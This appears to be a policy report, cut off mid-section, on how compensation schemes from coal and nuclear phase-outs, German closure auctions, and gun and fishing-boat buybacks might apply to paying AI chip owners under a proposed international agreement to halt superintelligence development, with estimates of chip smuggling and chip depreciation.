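# Where power-plant closure precedents mislead about compensating AI chip owners

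## What would chip owners be compensated for, and why look to power plants?

A phase-out is a legally required or negotiated end to a type of power generation by set dates. When a government phases out coal or nuclear power early, it has to decide how to treat the companies that own the plants. Economists call these plants stranded assets, meaning assets that lose value before the end of their expected life because policy, technology or demand changed. Germany paid many owners to close their plants, while the Netherlands mostly gave owners ten years' warning and no money.

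Owners of AI chips, which are processors designed mainly for AI work, could one day face a similar order. The largest data centres hold the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia model that researchers use as a unit of comparison. Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would place most AI chips under foreign inspection and ban some of their most valuable uses, though owners could generally keep the chips. No government has adopted such an agreement. If one did, somebody would have to work out what to pay the owners, and past power-plant closures are an obvious place to start.

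### Why an agreement would control chips

Developers use AI chips to train models and to run them. In training, the chips adjust billions of numerical parameters until the model performs well. Running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and can then run on a cluster of only a few, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026).

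A government that wants to prevent more dangerous models has its best chance at the training stage, and chips are the part of training it can most easily watch. Chips are physical, expensive and hard to make, whereas anyone can copy software, and Barnett regards verifying that a trained model has been deleted as an unsolved problem. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk to other AI safety researchers, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make the world's main processors, but called the guess speculative.

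The regime Barnett describes would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather large clusters into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. It would also restrict research that reduces the computation needed for training, because otherwise small unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to train the models the ban is meant to prevent. Inference on existing models would stay legal. That matters more for compensation than anything else in the scheme, because customers pay for inference.

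### The chip provisions of the draft agreement

The most useful text to work from is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It has fifteen articles with commentary and aims to stop anyone from building an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, and a technical body would run the inspections. Scher and colleagues call most of their numbers best guesses and say the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

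The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100 chip. A covered chip cluster is any set of chips that totals more than 16 H100-equivalents and shares a building or a fast network. Total memory also counts, so owners can't stay under the threshold by using slow chips that hold a lot of data. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, or roughly $31,000 each, so the threshold exempts nearly all hobbyists but covers many companies and universities. The threshold could easily change. Scher put it at about eight in his August 2025 talk, and the commentary on the draft mentions eight as a possible later revision.

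Article V contains the main duties. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each country must find and consolidate every covered cluster on its territory, which means bringing it into a facility that the country has declared to the technical body. Each country must also file a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Any transfer needs 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Nobody may split a cluster into smaller sets to escape the rule.

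Owners would lose some freedom even over chips they no longer use. A broken, surplus or retired chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may destroy chips without supervision. Salvaging or reselling components from such hardware needs express authorisation. However, sales of AI chips between member countries carry a presumption of approval, so a second-hand market could survive under supervision.

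Appendix D, on locating and consolidating chips, has a staged timetable that starts with the largest clusters. The right-hand column below shows how long a cluster at the bottom of each band would take to reach 10^24 arithmetic operations, the threshold above which the draft bans training runs.

| Deadline | Clusters (H100-equivalents) | Treatment | Time to reach the training ban |
|---|---|---|---|
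| Day 1 | More than 10,000 | Usually stay in place under new monitoring | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 | Authorities locate and monitor them | 12 days |
| Day 100 | More than 100 | Those below 1,000 move to secured facilities | 117 days |
| Year 2 | More than 16 | Authorities finish tracking them down | 2 years |

The appendix does not quite fit Article V, which sets 120 days for every covered cluster, while the appendix allows about two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. For an owner of 40 chips, the difference is most of the hardware's useful life, which Scher and colleagues put at only a few years. Data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents can generally stay where they are if their owners can secure them, and clusters below 1,000 must move, but the appendix has no default for those in between.

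Consolidation does not require government ownership. Large data centres may stay privately owned and in place. Owners of small clusters may have to send their chips elsewhere and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this overly onerous, since cloud computing customers already work that way. Their argument is fair on convenience but less convincing on cost, because somebody still has to pay for the transport, the downtime and the space in another company's building.

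### What the draft offers owners

Scher and colleagues discuss payment briefly, in one paragraph of the draft's appendix. They suggest that governments may pay people and organisations to bring their chips in early. A government could buy the chips outright and place them in a monitored facility, or owners could keep control of their chips and house them there, with subsidised electricity to encourage this. Governments might also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them for use at a hidden site.

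All of this is voluntary, and its main purpose seems to be to help authorities find chips. Scher and colleagues rate each search method by the size of cluster it would help domestic authorities to find. They rate storage and compensation programmes as very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful at 1,000, but give no rating at 10,000 and above. This makes sense if the aim is to find small hidden clusters, such as a start-up's few servers in a back room, since inspectors have little need to pay anyone to reveal a building that draws as much power as a town. But the owners of those large buildings have by far the most money at stake. At the mid-2025 price, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion.

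The other passage on compensation is a single remark about US law. Scher and colleagues write that consolidation in the United States might happen under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. The Constitution also requires payment when a restriction on property is severe enough to count as a taking. Scher and colleagues don't say whether a training ban, or a duty to host inspectors, would be that severe.

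The draft contains no price formula. An owner could ask for book value, which is the purchase cost minus the depreciation recorded so far, or for market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay today. An ambitious owner would ask for the profits the chips would have earned. These sums could be very different, and the draft gives no basis for choosing among them. It mentions a "reduced" price for broken chips but doesn't specify the full price. The members of the Executive Council would fund the technical body's budget, but no article assigns compensation to it.

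Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they deliberately leave much of the detail to later annexes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, doesn't work out those costs either. It covers only technical feasibility and excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

### Four losses an owner could claim

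"Compensation for chips" could mean payment for any of four losses, which differ enormously in size.

The mildest loss comes from moving and monitoring chips. A company with 50,000 H100s in one building would keep the building and the chips, but would have to accommodate inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and perhaps limits on the speed of the connections between chips. A university with 64 would have to ship them to somebody else's data centre, which would probably leave it worse off per chip.

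Owners would also lose prohibited uses of their chips, above all large training runs. By the draft's figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach the banned level of computation in about 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. The limit for further training of existing models is ten times lower, so the same cluster would reach it in about 17 minutes. The technical body could authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but a company that built such a cluster to train leading models could no longer legally use it for its main purpose.

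The size of this loss depends on what else the chips can do. If customers want enough inference to fill the freed capacity, the owner might lose little more than the premium it paid for fast networking, which training needs far more than inference does. Otherwise, the chips would sit partly idle. An AI developer would lose more, because it would lose the value of all the future models it is no longer allowed to train. But that loss is to the developer's business, and it would occur even if the developer rented every chip it used. A compensation scheme for chip owners would need a rule on whether it covers such losses, or it would invite claims for many times the price of the hardware.

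A forced sale is different because the owner loses the chips entirely while someone else goes on using them. The draft's purchase programmes are voluntary, so one would not happen by default. It could happen if a government used its takings power, or if the Executive Council required a country to give up AI hardware after a violation.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying all existing chips, which would lengthen the time a cheating country needed to build a superintelligence, but judged that the benefit was not clearly worth the cost. They reserve the destruction of working chips mainly for cases where the agreement breaks down. A country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and either send its covered clusters to a location under Executive Council control or make them permanently inoperable. As a last resort, other countries could disable or destroy hardware by force. (Commentary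 on another version of the treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says consolidation would make it easier to "destroy" a persistent violator's chips, where Scher and colleagues write "disable".) A private owner could therefore lose everything if its own government withdraws, even if the owner has broken no rule.

Closing a power plant resembles forcing an owner to sell or destroy chips, but not much else on this list. When a coal plant closes, it stops earning income from generation, though its owner may still have a valuable site and grid connection. Closure payments compensate for the loss of that entire income, so they are a poor guide to the price of hosting inspectors or giving up one of several uses of a chip.

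Most large data centres are better compared to a nuclear plant that stays open than to a power plant that closes. Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant while the plant goes on selling electricity. The vast majority of AI chips are in relatively few facilities. Under the draft's default rules, the largest of these would mostly stay where they are and keep running permitted work, so closure is the wrong model for most of the hardware.

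The default might not hold, however, because Article VII requires chips to be off whenever the technical body cannot get sufficient assurance about their use. Barnett describes the same step as a last resort that would eliminate the economic benefits of continued inference. The owner would keep title to the building and the chips but could not run the chips. Legally this is a restriction on use, but if it lasts for several years it costs the owner about as much as destruction, because chips age even when they are off.

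The later an agreement arrives, the more of its cost is likely to come from the kinds of loss that resemble a plant closure. Scher and colleagues permitted inference because they judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of advancing superintelligence just by running. Developers have made progress since then. Barnett, writing a year later, would still permit inference on existing models, but warns that companies are racing to automate AI research and that once someone trains a model that can do this, even small clusters would need monitoring.

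### Why power plants at all?

Even so, power plants are a better guide to compensation than the precedents in the draft. Scher and colleagues rely mostly on arms control: the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the START treaties on nuclear missiles, and the Chemical Weapons Convention. These are good models for registers, inspections and supervised destruction, but they offer little guidance on price, because a government that scraps its own battleships has no private owner to pay. In his talk, Scher listed private ownership as a key difference between AI and nuclear weapons.

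The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, is a closer precedent because private companies made and used them. But Scher put the market for those chemicals at around $10 billion at the time, compared with a stock-market value of $4 trillion for Nvidia alone. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things, but no plausible correction would make the industries similar in size.

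Coal and nuclear closures involve expensive private assets, a government that wants them to stop operating, and owners with good lawyers. *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* (Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues) found that more than half of the countries with coal phase-out pledges have policies to compensate the people and companies affected. It put the total at over $200 billion (uncertainty range $163 billion to $258 billion). Not all of that goes to plant owners. The most common recipients are companies and national or regional governments, and a small share goes directly to workers.

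Governments have used at least five instruments to deal with owners' losses:

| Instrument | What settles the owner's loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | Owners' bids for the payment they would accept | German hard-coal plants |
| Negotiated payment | Bargaining between government and operators | German lignite plants |
| Court-ordered compensation | A ruling on the owners' property rights | German nuclear phase-out |
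| Long notice without cash | Years of further operation before the ban | Dutch coal ban |
| Recovery from customers | A charge on electricity bills that regulators approve | US utilities' stranded costs after market reform |

Nobody designed these instruments for computing hardware, and no published work appears to apply them to AI chips, so the comparison is this report's own. The closest papers draw on other precedents. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) applies tradable permits to AI computation to reward efficiency. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) draws on liability rules for commercial nuclear power, but it addresses harm that AI causes, so the money would go to victims, not chip owners. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" for large training runs, based on precedents from arms control, financial regulation and emergency mobilisation.

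The warning "Compute is not harm," from the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), applies here too. A coal plant emits carbon whenever it runs, so a climate policy succeeds by shutting it, but a chip used to answer customers' questions with an old model does nothing the draft agreement seeks to prevent. The draft can therefore leave so many chips running, and a government that paid to close them all would be buying much more than it needed.

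What could still carry over from power plants is a set of lessons about pricing, litigation and legitimacy.

Pricing a loss by any method except a pure auction requires some estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what the asset would have earned, and for how long, without the measure. A World Bank framework for coal closure recommends that governments first stop commissioning new plants and then signal clearly what is coming, so that fewer assets end up stranded, which keeps compensation down. For chips, the first step looks sound, but the second could backfire because early warning also gives people time to hide things. Scher worried that a government expecting inspectors in a year might set up a secret data centre before they arrived.

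If owners reject the offer, litigation determines the terms of their compensation. Foreign owners may be able to bring a claim against the state before an international tribunal under an investment treaty. *Arbitrating Climate Transition* (2025) discusses one such claim, in which the coal company Westmoreland alleged that a phase-out plan violated Canada's obligations under the North American Free Trade Agreement. CCSI, a centre for investment law and policy at Columbia University, notes that tribunals usually apply a standard of full reparation, which aims to restore the situation that would have existed without the unlawful act. For a chip owner, compensation could therefore include the profits it would have made from an AI boom.

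Legitimacy concerns whether payment makes the policy easier to accept. Nacke and colleagues found larger compensation in countries with more ambitious phase-out pledges. Payments may lead countries to make more ambitious pledges, or countries with ambitious pledges may have more owners and regions to pay; the correlation alone doesn't show which. CCSI argues that fossil fuel investors should receive nothing when government policy strands their assets, because they have no sound basis for expecting stable rules. If that argument works for coal, chip owners seem to have no better claim to stability, since their industry is younger and its regulation is far less settled.

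## Can an auction set the price of an asset that can be moved?

Plant owners know what their plants are worth, and they have an incentive to overstate it when a government offers to pay them to close. Germany addressed this problem for hard coal with a reverse auction, in which owners bid the payment they would accept to close a plant and the lowest bids won. An owner who asked for too much could lose to a competitor and get nothing. Germany is the only country to have retired coal plants early in this way, according to INET Oxford's *Coal phase out auctions are a transparent and cost-effective way*, a summary of research led by Sugandha Srivastav.

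A government buying AI chips would have the same problem and could reasonably consider an auction. However, owners could move their chips abroad while deciding what to bid, which German power-plant owners could not do with their plants.

### How the German auctions worked

The Bundestag's *Kohleausstiegsgesetz* (Coal Exit Act, 2020) set the auction rules. It first required the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal energy regulator, to publish a list of every hard-coal plant that had a permit to burn coal, with each plant's name, address, main fuel and capacity. Operators had two weeks to correct mistakes. To enter an auction, a plant needed a valid permit, and its operator had to supply the address, the capacity and three years of audited carbon dioxide emissions. Each bid had to cover a whole plant. Plants were ineligible if their operators had already made a binding commitment to close them.

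Each round had a price ceiling, which fell from €165,000 per megawatt of capacity in the first round to €89,000 in the last. *Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for the decline. A plant that closes later gives up fewer years of revenue, and a falling ceiling discourages owners from waiting.

Operators then submitted sealed bids. If the bids exceeded the capacity the regulator wanted to close, it ranked them by a simple ratio:

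score = bid per megawatt ÷ average annual CO2 emissions per megawatt

The regulator divided each plant's bid by its annual emissions and accepted bids from the lowest score upward until it reached its target. If plant A asked for €60,000 per megawatt and emitted 4,000 tonnes per megawatt each year, while plant B asked for €45,000 and emitted 2,000 tonnes, A would score 15 and B would score 22.5. A would therefore rank ahead of B even though it asked for more money per megawatt. The regulator paid each winner the amount it had bid once that plant's coal ban took effect.

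Finally, owners who held out risked being forced to stop burning coal without payment. From the fifth round, if owners offered too little capacity, the regulator made up the difference by ordering the oldest remaining plants to stop. After the auctions ended, all further closures would happen by such orders.

The table shows three of the seven rounds.

| Round | Capacity sought | Ceiling per MW | Winning bids per MW | Result |
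|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2020) | 4,000 MW | €165,000 | €6,047 to €150,000 | Too many bids; 4,788 MW won |
| Third (2021) | 2,480 MW | €155,000 | €0 to €155,000 | Too few bids |
| Seventh (2023) | 542 MW | €89,000 | €45,000 to €85,200 | About 280 MW of bids; one forced closure |

The average price in the first round was €66,259 per megawatt and the total was about €317 million, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). That average was only 40% of the ceiling. The third round had too few bidders, and the average rose to €102,799, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). That was 66% of a slightly lower ceiling. Competition seems to have saved a lot of money when there were enough bidders.

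The regulator applied the penalty in the last round. Bidders offered only about half the capacity sought, so it ordered the closure of the utility EnBW's HLB7, a plant of nearly 780 megawatts. EnBW received no payment, though it had 30 months before the ban took effect. At that round's highest price, a plant of this size would have received about €66 million. Over all seven rounds, 41 facilities with about 10.7 gigawatts won payment and the regulator ordered three others to stop burning coal, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023).

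Germany's coal phase-out auctions were fairly cheap, costing about €700 million by early 2023, according to research by Silvana Tiedemann and Finn Müller-Hansen (described in the Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros*, 2023). They were less good at closing the right plants for the right price. Winners received whatever they had bid, so an owner who could guess the highest winning bid had an incentive to ask for just under it. Scott and colleagues also warn that the prospect of compensation may have kept some loss-making plants open longer. Because modern plants ran for more hours, and so emitted more per megawatt, the ranking favoured closing them over older and dirtier ones.

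All of this relied on a fixed and known set of plants. The regulator knew how many there were and where, and the Act banned new ones, so nobody could build a plant in order to sell it. Owners could have a plant treated as up to three years younger, which moved it down the list for forced closure, by showing that they had modernised it. But only investments that entered their accounts between 2010 and the end of 2019 counted. Parliament passed the Act in July 2020, so owners who read the final rule could no longer invest in order to qualify.

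### What changes when the asset can leave

A plant owner's minimum bid is roughly the value of continuing to operate. Scott and colleagues define this bid as the revenue the owner would give up, plus other costs of closing early. If a plant would earn €50,000 per megawatt over its remaining life, a rational owner should accept €55,000.

A chip owner has more options. Let D be the chip's value in legal domestic use, A the price a foreign buyer would pay after shipping costs, and H the value of running the chip in secret. Let q and p be the chances of being caught when exporting or hiding it, and L the loss if caught, including the chip itself. The minimum bid is then:

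minimum bid = the highest of D, A − qL, and H − pL

With a power plant, the second and third terms hardly exist. With chips, either could set the price.

Suppose a chip is worth $15,000 in domestic use and $25,000 to a buyer abroad, and a government offers $20,000 for it in an auction. If the chip were a power plant, which can't be moved, the owner would accept and be $5,000 better off. But the chip's owner can get $5,000 more by selling it abroad, so they would reject the government's offer.

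How much this matters depends on where the chip goes. The draft agreement permits sales between member countries, subject to approval, so a chip sold to another member would still be monitored. The first government would have failed to buy it, but the sale wouldn't weaken the agreement. A sale to a hidden site or a non-member would be serious. According to its notes, the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It forbids chip sales to non-members, partly to make access to chips a reason to join.

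If the sale is illegal and the owner loses the full $25,000 when caught, the government's $20,000 offer is the better deal once the chance of being caught exceeds 20%. At 25%, the illegal sale is worth $18,750 on average, so the owner does better to surrender the chip. At 10%, it is worth $22,500, and the government would need to add a fine of more than $25,000 to make surrender the better choice.

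Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling to China by the AI research group Epoch AI, assumes as its central case that journalists and authorities have detected about a quarter of the diverted computing capacity, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. That range includes the break-even point of 20%. It also probably overstates enforcers' success, because investigators can uncover a scheme without recovering the money from everyone who sold into it.

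The government could raise its offer to $25,000, but then the foreign buyer sets the price for every chip, including those that would never have left the country. An owner who would have accepted just over $15,000 can point to the foreign price and ask for $10,000 more. For 10,000 chips, that raises the government's bill by up to $100 million, even if no chips are exported.

Traders can also import chips to sell to the government. Suppose a broken chip costs $2,000 abroad and the government pays $20,000 for any chip of that model. A trader can make up to $18,000 on each broken chip, less shipping. Each purchase uses up some of the budget without removing any working capacity. Germany's auction didn't have this problem because nobody could import a defunct power plant and bid it in.

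Paying less for broken chips, as the draft suggests, would help but not solve the problem. To keep the chips from being repaired for secret use, the government has to pay at least as much as a would-be repairer. If repairers at home and abroad pay similar prices, almost any offer that beats them will also attract broken chips from abroad. So the scheme needs a rule about which chips are eligible, whatever it pays.

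Imports of working chips are a more awkward case. Buying them from a country outside the agreement brings unmonitored capacity under control, which is the agreement's purpose, but it also raises prices outside the agreement and gives anyone still making chips there a reason to make more. A government that wants to buy such chips should do so through a separate programme with its own budget, so that its domestic auction does not unintentionally make it the global buyer of last resort.

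### How many chips already go astray

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had already moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's computing capacity. Earlier estimates by other researchers were somewhat lower, but the ranges overlap.

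Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest of the total is inferred from what may have gone undetected. The alleged cases range from six chips, in the case of a college student, to about 80,000, in the case of the server maker Supermicro. In early 2026 the US Department of Justice indicted several Supermicro employees for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of servers reaching China, in April and May 2025, although prosecutors seem to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. A plea deal in a 2025 case against the company Hao Global covers another 1,776 chips. Most of the other allegations remain unproven in court.

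Trade statistics provide more evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade figures from two countries often disagree for mundane reasons, so the gap alone would be weak evidence, but it fits with the criminal cases.

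Nvidia no longer disputes that its chips are being smuggled. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were taking Nvidia's advanced chips to China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that the company had developed software to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone.

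The price gap in the example above is realistic too. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Export controls created much of that gap by making chips scarce in one country and not in others. An agreement that restricted chip use inside member countries could create a similar gap between members and non-members, and this gap would affect chips that people already own.

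However, much of the evidence behind these figures concerns hardware that left the supply chain before it reached a legitimate data centre. It shows that chips in transit are easy to lose, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the owner of a working cluster would unplug it and sell the parts.

### What governments learned from buying guns and boats

Firearms and fishing vessels are closer to chips in this respect than power plants are. Owners can move or replace both, and they can hide firearms. Governments have been buying both for decades.

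Australia ran the best-known gun buyback in 1996 and 1997, after the Port Arthur massacre. It banned most semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns, paid owners for them and collected about 650,000. Owners could not easily use the money to buy the same gun again, because possession became illegal and imports of the banned types stopped, but they could buy other guns. Philip Alpers, a gun-policy researcher at the University of Sydney, found that by 2012 Australians had imported roughly as many firearms as the country had destroyed, nearly all of types that remained legal. The scheme had a much more lasting effect on the types of guns people owned than on the number. A chip buyback could have a similar result if owners spent the money on newer chips, which would be worse because those chips would be faster.

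Most gun buybacks in the United States are local and voluntary, and the results have been poor. *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2021) found no evidence that they reduced gun crime and could rule out a fall of more than 1.3% in the following year. One likely reason is that people hand in guns they no longer want. *Missing the Target* (Kuhn and colleagues, 2002) compared handguns from buybacks in Milwaukee with those used in killings there, and found that the buyback guns were more often old, small-calibre revolvers. In 2022 a man took dozens of 3D-printed gun parts to a buyback in Utica, New York, and said he left with $21,000 in gift cards. A flat payment per chip would similarly attract the oldest hardware, along with anything else that qualified.

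New Zealand handled the pricing better in 2019, when it banned most semi-automatic weapons after the Christchurch attacks. It paid owners 95% of a gun's listed price if it was nearly new, 70% if used and 25% if in poor condition. The police collected more than 50,000 guns. But most of the newly banned weapons were not registered, and estimates of how many existed varied severalfold, so the Auditor-General could not tell whether the police had collected most of them or only a minority. New Zealand opened a full firearms register only in 2023, after the buyback. Buying back chips before registering them would be a serious mistake, because a few thousand missing chips would matter far more than a few thousand missing rifles.

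Fishing-vessel buybacks try to protect fish stocks by shrinking the fleet. In the 1990s, the US government spent nearly $25 million buying out 79 New England boats that fished for cod and similar species. The government's audit office reported in 2000 that 62 previously inactive boats had since started fishing for the same species. Their owners held unused permits, and with fewer competitors it became worthwhile to fish again. The European Union used to subsidise owners who transferred boats to countries outside the EU, as well as those who scrapped them. The transfers moved fishing capacity without removing it, and the EU stopped subsidising them after 2004.

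Chips sitting in a warehouse are like idle permits. If a buyback makes computing capacity scarcer, the rental price rises and those chips become worth switching on. The draft agreement's controls on surplus and retired chips address this only for chips the inspectors know about.

A reverse auction can also run into the Milwaukee problem, since the boats that earn least can bid lowest. A ranking like Germany's could help. If a government divides each bid by the chip's capacity in H100-equivalents, an old chip can win only at a very low price. Critics faulted the German formula for closing modern plants first, but a government buying chips would probably want the newest ones first, since they are the most useful for training the models the agreement bans.

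### Most large clusters will stay where they are

The case against this worry is that an installed rack needs a building with power, cooling and fast connections, and such buildings are currently scarcer than the chips. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) argues in *The Second Contract*, an investment newsletter, that this scarcity is why operators rarely dismantle installed racks. When a customer's contract ends, the operator rents the same machines to someone else, because any income above the running costs is better than leaving them idle.

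Lenders reinforce this. According to the newsletter, credit agreements at three cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, exclude the servers from the usual permission to dispose of equipment in the ordinary course of business. Under these terms, an owner who shipped the chips abroad would breach its loan as well as the agreement. These three companies may not represent the whole industry, but heavily indebted owners like them might otherwise be the most tempted to sell.

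Operators of large sites can also serve foreign customers remotely, so the value of domestic use already includes much of the foreign demand. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the formula for a minimum bid is therefore close to the one for a power plant. The term D dominates because A is much lower when the owner has to abandon a powered building to get it, and because nobody can run that many chips in secret for long.

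This reply seems right for large sites, but a large owner can have chips in many places. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the difference as possible diversion, though its model allows for none of those chips having reached China. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. Whatever explains the gap of about 50,000 chips, a comparable gap in a list of power stations is hard to imagine.

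The conditions that keep racks in place could also weaken. An agreement that banned large training runs might leave some data centres with spare power and cooling. The chips would then be easier to sell than the spare capacity, especially if a buyer abroad faced no such ban. For now, mobility matters mainly for chips in transit and for clusters small enough to fit in a van, such as 16 H100s in two ordinary servers.

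### What to keep, and what has to come first

A price ceiling would work for chips, but not one that parliament fixes years ahead. Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal* points out that the ceilings in Germany's coal-closure auctions kept falling after power prices soared in the energy crisis, which made closing unattractive. It adds that three of the four rounds from the third to the sixth attracted too few bids. Many chips gained value in 2026, so a ceiling based on the previous year's prices could have left an auction short of bids in the same way. Tying the ceiling to current market prices for each model and condition would be safer.

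Payments that fall over time should also carry over from power plants to chips, perhaps falling monthly instead of yearly. They encourage owners to sell early if the alternative is to wait, but if the alternative is to export the chips, they also encourage owners to export early.

The compulsory backstop is the most powerful feature and the easiest to misuse. An order to surrender chips without payment after a deadline reduces D, the value of legal domestic use, to almost nothing, but it does not change A or H. In the earlier example, the owner's fallback at home drops from $15,000 to zero, but the $20,000 offer is still less than the $25,000 a buyer abroad would pay. Unless the authorities already know where the chips are, the threat mostly frightens owners who would have complied anyway. EnBW could not avoid its order this way because HLB7 could not be moved to another country.

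So the register has to come before the auction. The draft agreement already requires one, but it lists serial numbers only "where available", which isn't good enough for payment. A serial number lets an inspector check that the chip being handed over is the one in the record, and that nobody has already been paid for it. Registration also makes it riskier to hide or export a chip, because the record shows whose name a missing chip was registered under. This should be manageable for new chips, because so few factories make them that authorities could record each one before its first sale. The notes on If Anyone Builds It also mention banning the production of new AI chips altogether if smuggling proves impossible to prevent.

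Existing chips are harder, but a small payment before any auction could help. A government could pay owners a modest fee to register their chips and guarantee that only registered chips will qualify for larger sums later. This would use the draft's voluntary payments to find small clusters, which is what they do best.

The scheme also needs a cut-off date before the announcement, as in the German rule on modernisation. Only chips in the country by that date would qualify, and the owner would have to prove it with invoices or customs records. This is a little unfair to somebody who bought a server in good faith a week after the cut-off. The government could refund such buyers what they paid, which would leave importers of broken chips with no profit.

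Even then, an auction needs enough bidders. Germany negotiated with the owners of its large lignite plants because two companies, RWE and EPH, dominated the industry and would not have had to compete. The largest chip fleets also belong to a few companies, so a government buying from them would probably have to negotiate too. Universities, start-ups and small cloud firms are numerous enough to bid against one another, but their chips are the easiest to move. An auction for those chips should wait until the register can show which ones are missing.

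## Do chips lose value too fast for power-plant timetables?

Even with a register of the chips it is buying, a government still needs a price for each one. The obvious method is a depreciation schedule. A coal plant can run for 40 years, while Scher and colleagues put the useful life of AI hardware at only a few years, so it seems that payments for chips should start at the purchase price and fall steeply to zero within perhaps three to six years. A schedule would also be easy to administer, because an official would need only the invoice and the date.

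Chip lifespans are roughly as short as the argument assumes, but its conclusion that chips lose value fast fit 2026 poorly, when many became more valuable as they aged. Short lifespans matter much more for two other practices in power-plant policy: compensating owners by giving them years of notice, and letting courts decide what owners are owed a decade later.

### How long a chip lasts

Chips physically last longer than most people assume. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud shut down its last Nvidia P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and that Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. Neither company did so because the chips had stopped working. At one US supercomputing centre, staff replaced 0.36% of A100s (Nvidia's 2020 model) and 0.82% of H100s per year. The H100 figure is very imprecise because it rests on about two dead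 cards, but the often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year still looks far too high. That rate comes from Meta's records of training its Llama 3 model, which counted interruptions to the job, including memory errors that mostly need only a restart.

A chip's accounting life is the period over which its owner spreads the cost. Nearly all the large owners use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year. A $40,000 chip on a six-year schedule therefore loses $6,667 of book value a year. In January 2025 Meta moved to five and a half years for most servers and Amazon cut some of its servers from six years to five, while Alphabet, Microsoft and CoreWeave used six. Zeoli still gave six years as the usual figure in September 2026. CoreWeave's lenders also agreed to six years, with no salvage value at the end, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The investor Michael Burry thinks these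 lives are too long and estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Economic life is harder to observe. It lasts as long as the chip earns more than it costs to run, and more than the owner could earn by giving its space and electricity to a newer chip. This is the life that should matter to a government, because it determines what the owner gives up. Book value isn't meant to measure it. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal 2026) explains that depreciation spreads a past cost over time and doesn't track what a buyer would pay today.

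### The market in 2026

*AI Chip Lifespans*, published in December 2025 by Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), makes a good case that chips depreciate steeply. Nvidia releases a new generation every 12 to 18 months, and each does more computation per watt. If a data centre is short of electricity, its owner can earn several times as much by giving the same power to new chips, so an old chip could become worthless while it still works. Selling it would also be difficult, because the companies equipped to run used chips are largely the ones trying to sell them.

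Rental prices seemed consistent with this. Silicon Data, which publishes chip price indices, put the H100 at $2.10 an hour and the A100 at $1.35 that month. Princeton CITP took these rents to be the cost of running the chips plus a small margin.

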